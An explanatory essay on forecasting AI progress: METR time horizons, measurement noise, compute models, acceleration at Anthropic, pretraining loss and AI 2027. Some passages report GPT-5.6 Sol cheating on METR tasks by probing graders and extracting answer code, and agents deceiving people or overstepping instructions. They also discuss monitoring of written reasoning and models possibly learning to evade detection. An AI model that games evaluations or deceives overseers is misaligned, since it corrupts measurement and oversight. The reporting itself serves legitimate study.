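In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, fourteen months of doubling every 196 days would give four or five hours, and doubling every 131 days would give about nine. Reaching 16 hours takes four doublings, or one every three and a half months. Extending the original seven-month trend would have underestimated Mythos Preview's horizon by nearly two doublings.

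To extrapolate from Mythos Preview, a forecaster multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so that number is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 131 days, 3.4 doublings from May 2026 take about 15 months, and AI would have an even chance of completing month-long tasks by the summer of 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, the same growth takes about 22 months, which gives a date of early 2028. The 89-day rate gives a date of about March 2027.

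An error in the starting point has a limited effect on the forecast, because each doubling takes only a few months. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, AI would reach a month-long horizon one doubling, or four to six months, sooner. The required success rate matters more. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, a gap of nearly three and a half doublings. If that gap persists, AI will take about twice as long to reach a month-long horizon at 80% reliability as at 50%.

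### Running out of long tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the best models were failing very few. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, since METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

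The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote in a comment quoted by Understanding AI.

Cheating has also made the measurement harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out how the final answer would be tested. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement.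 The difference between 11 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate.

METR didn't add GPT-5.6 Sol to the chart, and Mythos Preview remained its last point until November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then replaced the chart with a broader set of evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* report, the new version includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take people about a working week,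 and that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

If those secondhand figures are right, going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a month requires about two doublings, which would take a little over seven months. AI would then reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2027, close to the date implied by the 131-day doubling time.

By contrast, models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment, and the answers can't be checked automatically.

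### How much depends on the analysis

Analysts can get noticeably different horizons from the same results. In March 2026 METR found that a penalty on steep slopes had made all its fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Alexander Barry, who described the correction in a research note for METR (2026), also found other weak points. One is that the curve predicts that a strong model will succeed almost every time on very short tasks. Real models occasionally fail easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. He found that other reasonable curves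 lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. Forecasters who worry about reliability may therefore be reading too much into the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

The choice of tasks matters about as much. Roughly 15 percent of them are public, and without those the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the answers, although the drop looks like a sign that the model had seen them. Most of the drop comes from a handful of public tasks that involve optimizing a program, and Opus 4.6 is good at optimization generally. Barry took the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect the result.

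Human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam were probably a little lucky. This exaggerates the horizons of the best models. His rough correction lowers them by about 30 percent, though he couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

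These errors would be a serious problem for someone who needed to know whether a model can do 8 hours of work or 16. They do less damage to the trend. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor k, then

log₂(k × t₅₀) = log₂(k) + log₂(t₅₀)

so the whole line on the chart moves up or down and its slope stays the same. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, confirmed this by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation.

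An error that grows with task length could still change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the true trend would be steeper than the chart shows.

### What a tenfold gain means

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether the two gains represent similar improvements in AI.

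METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that converts human time to difficulty for AI. The curve can rise steeply in some places and gently in others, but it never falls. They fitted a single curve to the data from all 26 AI systems.

The curve is close to a straight line for most of its length, but it is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average hardly any harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes, so a slight improvement can take a model from failing most tasks in this range to passing most of them, which raises its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. An increase from 2 to 30 minutes is nearly four doublings, more than separate Mythos Preview's horizon from a month of work, but it takes much less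 improvement than four doublings elsewhere on the curve.

The new curve was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, especially for six systems from around the time of GPT-4 with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the finding hardly changes the 16-hour starting point. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute that horizons had grown exponentially, but their finding undermines the practice of treating every doubling as an equal amount of progress.

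Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability at the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to average out the flat stretch. Its chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

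An extrapolation depends on the task-length labels, though. The shape of the curve beyond 30 hours is unknown, because the 228 tasks stop there. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, horizons could pass from one to the other in a few weeks. If month-long tasks require something that shorter ones don't, such as learning from mistakes made weeks earlier, horizons could stall while ability kept rising at the same rate. Gregory Lewis argues more generally in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

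### Whether the trend depends on compute

A trend line doesn't explain why the trend would continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to explain this by linking time horizons to compute, which had also grown exponentially since 2019.

Their model has two parts. The first makes a model's horizon Y depend on its effective compute, the product of its training compute C and the gain from better algorithms A. If the relationship is a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^γ, then the growth rates are related by

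g(Y) = γ × [g(A) + g(C)]

The second part explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the standard economic model of this process, algorithms end up improving at a steady rate of g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E), where λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If companies increase training and experimental compute in step, E and C grow at the same rate, so

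g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(C)

Everything in front of g(C) is a constant. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of horizons halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the developers had used the same algorithms throughout each family. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, with about the same slope for both families. The fit improved when they adjusted for some models being too large for their training data. They didn't consider this evidence decisive, since it covers only two families and the lines level off somewhat at the top.

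They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. In this projection, AI can complete month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

A milestone reached before 2028 would avoid most of the delay, and horizons have grown faster since the paper than the seven-month trend it extends. Unless compute growth sped up in the same proportion, the relationship between compute growth and horizon growth, which the model assumes is constant, has changed. The model also assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments, not of researchers, holds back research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out AI systems speeding up progress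 by doing the research themselves. Their dates are best read as estimates of when milestones would arrive if compute growth slowed and AI did not make up for it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the test for acceleration

Software tasks are only one kind of test, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Averaging the scores would be misleading, because no model has been tested on every benchmark and 60 percent on a hard one can be more impressive than 90 percent on an easy one. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, based on how well each test-taker did on each test.

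METR's method is related to this, but it uses the time a task takes humans as the measure of difficulty. The ECI doesn't need human times, so it can include benchmarks for which nobody has timed people. However, its units have no meaning by themselves. From scores of about 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 150 for GPT-5, a reader can tell which model is better and how the gap compares with other gaps, but not what either model can do.

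Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) investigates whether progress has sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, which for the logarithm of the horizon means a constant doubling time. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

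A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Epoch fitted each curve to models released up to a certain date, checked the predictions for the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines did best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models such as o1. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because models taking it get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't been training them for. There was also only about a year of earlier data, which may have been too little to reveal a change.

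Epoch couldn't determine whether the acceleration was a single step or is still going on, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as two straight lines. With two straight lines, horizons keep doubling at the new, faster rate, whereas with a hyperbola each doubling takes less time than the last, which makes the forecast date for month-long tasks much earlier. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had found that a constant doubling time fitted their data much better than a hyperbola did, but their data included few reasoning models.

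Epoch also cautioned that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both, so developers can easily train models on them with reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

### Software agents and other work

The time horizon measures present-day AI agents on well-specified software tasks that a program can score. Extending the trend to a month of work assumes that the agents of 2027 will be recognizably the same kind of system, and that the tasks will be longer versions of the same kind of task.

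Much paid work differs from these tasks because people draw on years of familiarity with a project, deal with colleagues, and often find out only later whether they did the right thing. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test did. It found similar exponential trends at different levels in other areas of work, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The concept hardly applies in some areas, such as understanding videos, where METR found that the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

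*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap for real research work. Ramez Naam compared horizons that people had inferred from models' ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the chart by about 22 months at the 131-day rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which would mean the lag is getting longer. Four months is roughly one doubling time, too short to establish a trend. Still, the gap implies a large correction to forecasts that use the horizon to predict when coding will be automated, such as AI 2027.

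Alignment researchers can learn more about the systems they study here than from a survey median, because these systems exist and people can examine their behavior. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering work from March to June, describes agents that complete software projects of days or weeks when success is easy to verify but are much weaker at strategic judgment. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to succeed or appear to succeed. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

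METR also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. From the results and information about how the companies had built the models, it concluded that the most advanced ones still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. People who monitor an agent can read this reasoning, so the length of task a model can complete without it is a rough measure of how much the model could do unobserved. A system with a horizon of 16 hours with written reasoning and a few minutes without it would be capable but fairly easy to watch. Its ordinary time horizon would be the same as that of a system that could do 16 hours of work without leaving a readable trace.

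METR was partly reassured that the cheating that spoiled the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look good, had monitored its use inside the company, and had reported incidents to METR. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

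## Measuring acceleration inside an AI company

METR's time-horizon chart mostly covers models that companies have released. A company's staff may use a new model for months before customers can, and they use it partly to build the next one. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the signs should appear inside the companies first, in data that outsiders rarely see.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR look for such signs. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR took no payment, though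 Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Twice the earlier rate

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

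The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Steady progress appears as a straight line on such an index, so METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope before. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models improve about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

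The interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR made other choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

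Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the large Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The difference matters for forecasting because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same few months, while a lasting increase in the rate of progress gains more time each year.

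The truth could also be a mixture. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. The chart has few models, so it is hard to choose between this version and METR's from the fit alone.

### Whether AI is the cause

METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, and stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise, then AI alone has raised it to

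1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrived at about 1.7, and moved their forecasts earlier as a result.

The most serious challenge came from Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had criticized Cotra's biological anchors. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published, he pointed out that the industry's best scores on the ordinary Epoch index had already started rising about twice as fast in 2024. The change came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models and so took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also suddenly doubled, with a roughly straight line before and after.

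Nobody had attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's speed-up should have a different cause, when Anthropic might have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. If AI agents had caused a second doubling after the one from reasoning, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original rate, but it isn't.

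METR partly allows for this. It said that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80 percent figure applies to what sustains the faster pace today. But OpenAI's models kept improving at the faster rate after 2024 without much help from agents, so the persistence of Anthropic's faster rate is not in itself evidence that AI is responsible, and METR needed some other reason to think so.

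In May 2026, Todd had already noticed a similar pattern in company revenues. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and most of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. An industry's growth rate can rise in this way even if each company keeps growing at the same rate.

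METR's findings differed from what its staff had expected. Mowshowitz reports that they had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on redacted material, which included a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

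Outsiders can examine the slope of the index, as dprkay did, but not the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, which they would need to answer Nostalgebraist. They also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it.

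Parts of the process also weaken the result a little. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. During this period, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed all of this voluntarily.

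The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute this to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. In papers filed for its stock offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted parts, thought Anthropic had already met it.

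In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

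No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The best public index gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so "about two" and "not yet two" are both defensible readings. A company that wants to avoid crossing a threshold set at exactly two therefore has considerable freedom in deciding when it has reached two.

### From doubled progress to tenfold speed

Cotra argued that AI can double overall progress only by speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, so a doubling would be a much larger effect than it may sound, even for systems that write most of a company's code. Her argument has several steps, each of which depends on a different assumption.

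The first quantity she needed was the rate at which algorithms must improve. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the rates for algorithms and training compute:

g = g(A) + g(C)

METR had ruled out faster growth in compute, so algorithms had to supply the whole acceleration. If total growth doubles while g(C) stays the same, g(A) must rise by a factor x, where

x = 2 + g(C) / g(A)

The value of x is 3 if compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, and 2.5 if algorithms had been contributing twice as much as compute. Cotra considered this range reasonable but widened it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Epoch's growth rates for the years after 2020 (3.6-fold a year for compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms) would put x slightly above 3.

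This step assumes that points on a capability index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If Anthropic has been getting more points from the same effective compute, for example by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, algorithmic progress has sped up by less than the formula implies.

Her next question was how much faster the researchers must be. They discover better algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and each test uses compute. Cotra used a Cobb–Douglas formula, the standard way for economists to describe output that needs two inputs:

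research output = L^a × E^(1−a)

L is labor, E is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on labor, which she set at one half. If E grows only as it would have anyway, multiplying output by x requires multiplying labor by x^(1/a), or x². An x between 2 and 3 therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The weight of one half is a simplification, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Weight on labor | Labor needed if x = 2 | Labor needed if x = 3 |
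|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Companies that have plenty of ideas but too little computing power belong near the bottom of the table. In the extreme case, progress depends only on experimental compute, not labor. Whitfill and colleagues assumed this when they projected time horizons under a compute slowdown. If AI labor really has raised Anthropic's rate of progress by 70 percent, that assumption no longer holds at Anthropic.

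The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, Anthropic hired more people and bought more compute each year, which roughly offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, but the company still hires at about the old rate. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

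Sustaining a speedup takes more and more labor as researchers use up ideas. Suppose labor and experimental compute had each been doubling every year, which kept progress steady, and AI then makes the discovery of algorithms 2.5 times as fast. At first this takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as much labor. After three months the researchers have used up seven and a half months' worth of ideas, four and a half more than hiring and new compute can offset. To compensate, they need 2^(4.5/12), or about 1.3, times as much research output, which takes 1.3² times as much labor and raises the total labor multiplier to about 10.5. After six months it would be about 18.

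Cotra estimated the required uplift at about 10, though she thought substantially more or less was plausible. The figure depends on how long AI has been the main cause of the acceleration, which METR's published findings don't establish. If reasoning training caused most of the speed-up in late 2025, as Nostalgebraist suspects, the required uplift could be much smaller.

Cotra used "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI speeds up the people using it, which she considered a stronger effect than adding staff. Ten people working for one hour get much less done than one person working for ten hours, because they have to divide up the problem and wait for one another. She compared the effect to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubted that any amount of hiring would have let Anthropic match it.

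That comparison with someone who works ten times faster at everything fits poorly with some of what METR found. Such a person would also be ten times faster at the most important parts of model training, but AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions there, although researchers described "signs of life". Agents may instead remove nearly all the delay from some kinds of work and little from others, in which case people would shift toward projects where the agents help most. Alignment researchers would then need to study a research staff of people and many agents, with people still making the most important decisions, before they had to study a fully automated laboratory.

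### Asking people how much AI helps

Cotra found some support for her estimate in informal reports from Anthropic employees, who said internal models gave them an uplift of about 12. Their figure is close to hers, but people have been very bad at judging this kind of uplift.

The best-known evidence is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterward, they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

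The developers had misjudged their own times by a factor of roughly 1.19 / 0.8, or 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, a reported uplift of 12 would still mean a true uplift of 8. But we have no reason to expect the error to stay the same size, and a year's research is harder to judge than a task finished that afternoon. Most people also have no clear idea how long their current work would take without AI, because they have stopped doing it that way.

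The trial's result is weak evidence about today's agents, which can do far more than the tools of early 2025. METR tried to run a newer version, but in February 2026 it reported that developers' habits had changed too much for the design to work well. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of the developers were holding back some tasks, the ones on which they expected AI to help most, because they did not want to do them without AI.

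Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits all ten, the trial shows that AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, but if the developer withholds the five that AI speeds up, it shows no benefit. METR thought the actual bias was more limited because it seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but concluded that its new estimates probably understated the benefit. The study was also likely to be missing the heaviest users of AI. A cut in pay had made it less attractive to developers, and individual tasks were difficult to time when developers ran several agents at once.

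Surveys avoid these problems because respondents don't have to give up AI, but they again rely on self-assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a staff survey as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier findings that such answers are badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

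METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests showed that the model couldn't do research in key areas. Its more lasting criticism was that Anthropic had asked only about full automation. AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of it, and asking whether the model can replace a researcher won't detect that speedup.

Companies can also count what their employees produce. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. It added that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

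Thomas Kwa (2026), first author of METR's time-horizon paper, asked in a research note what the figure would mean if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. He concluded that every standard economic model he tried implied an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. In a formula like Cotra's, for instance, eight times as much code yields √8, or 2.8, times as much research if coding has half the weight, and 2 times as much if it has a third. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. Verbose code would lower all of these figures, and AI that also helps people choose and interpret experiments would raise them.

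### Seven times faster on pretraining loss

OpenAI has published data on pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text before developers train it to reason and to act as an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use prediction error, or loss, as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. He expressed it as log-perplexity:

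log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is like going from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

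*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A developer would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one. The simple scaling law predicts no such change, because steady growth in effective compute reduces the loss by a constant percentage each year, so the absolute reduction gets slightly smaller each year.

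There is an ordinary explanation for the bend in METR's line that doesn't require AI to have begun speeding up its own development. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. After the fix, OpenAI would have had a backlog of ideas and a great deal of unused compute to apply to its next few models. gw thought this should be the default explanation and that METR was wrong to leave it out.

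The scores give gw some support. GPT-4 came out only a few months after ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, yet the difference of 0.08 between the two models equals more than three and a half years of decline at METR's pre-2026 rate. Loss must therefore have improved very little between GPT-4 and the start of 2026, and almost any recovery will look dramatic compared with such an unusually slow period.

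Loss also misses much of what makes recent models useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool that can help predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't improve its loss either.

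OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, while the Epoch index and the MCI, another capability index, did not. In a note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. If a finished model gained less from reasoning at length than its predecessors did, its scores could stay on trend even though the underlying network had become much better at predicting text. METR presented this only as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

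The explanations for the loss curve should become easier to tell apart in 2027. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, the decline in loss should slow once the delayed ideas and spare compute run out. If AI is now doing enough of the research to cause the acceleration, the decline should continue at its new rate or steepen, even though each further improvement will be harder to find.

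## Modelling the automation of AI research: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. To get a date from this estimate, a forecaster also has to model what happens as AI takes over more of the research and the remaining ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has built such forecasting models since it published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025.

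### Davidson's feedback loop

The central mechanism in these models comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff. Davidson estimated the compute needed for AGI using Cotra's method, then divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of the tasks than to do 20 percent of them. Between those two points, each increase in effective compute lets AI do more of the research, which produces better algorithms and so increases effective compute again.

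Models of this type usually describe the improvement of algorithms with a formula such as

g(A) = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of algorithms, g(A) is its growth rate, and δ is a constant. R is research output, which combines the work of people and AI with experiments. The exponent λ is less than 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do all the research, a company has to keep increasing R to hold progress steady. Once AI does part of it, R rises with A, and progress speeds up if R^λ grows faster than A^β.

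With Davidson's own settings, his model puts AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data his model gives a median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, which has a similar structure, gives 2034.

### The scenario and its model

AI 2027 continues a story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which stopped after its chapter on 2026. In the Astral Codex Ten summary by Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model, and the US government brings the AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defense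 contractors.

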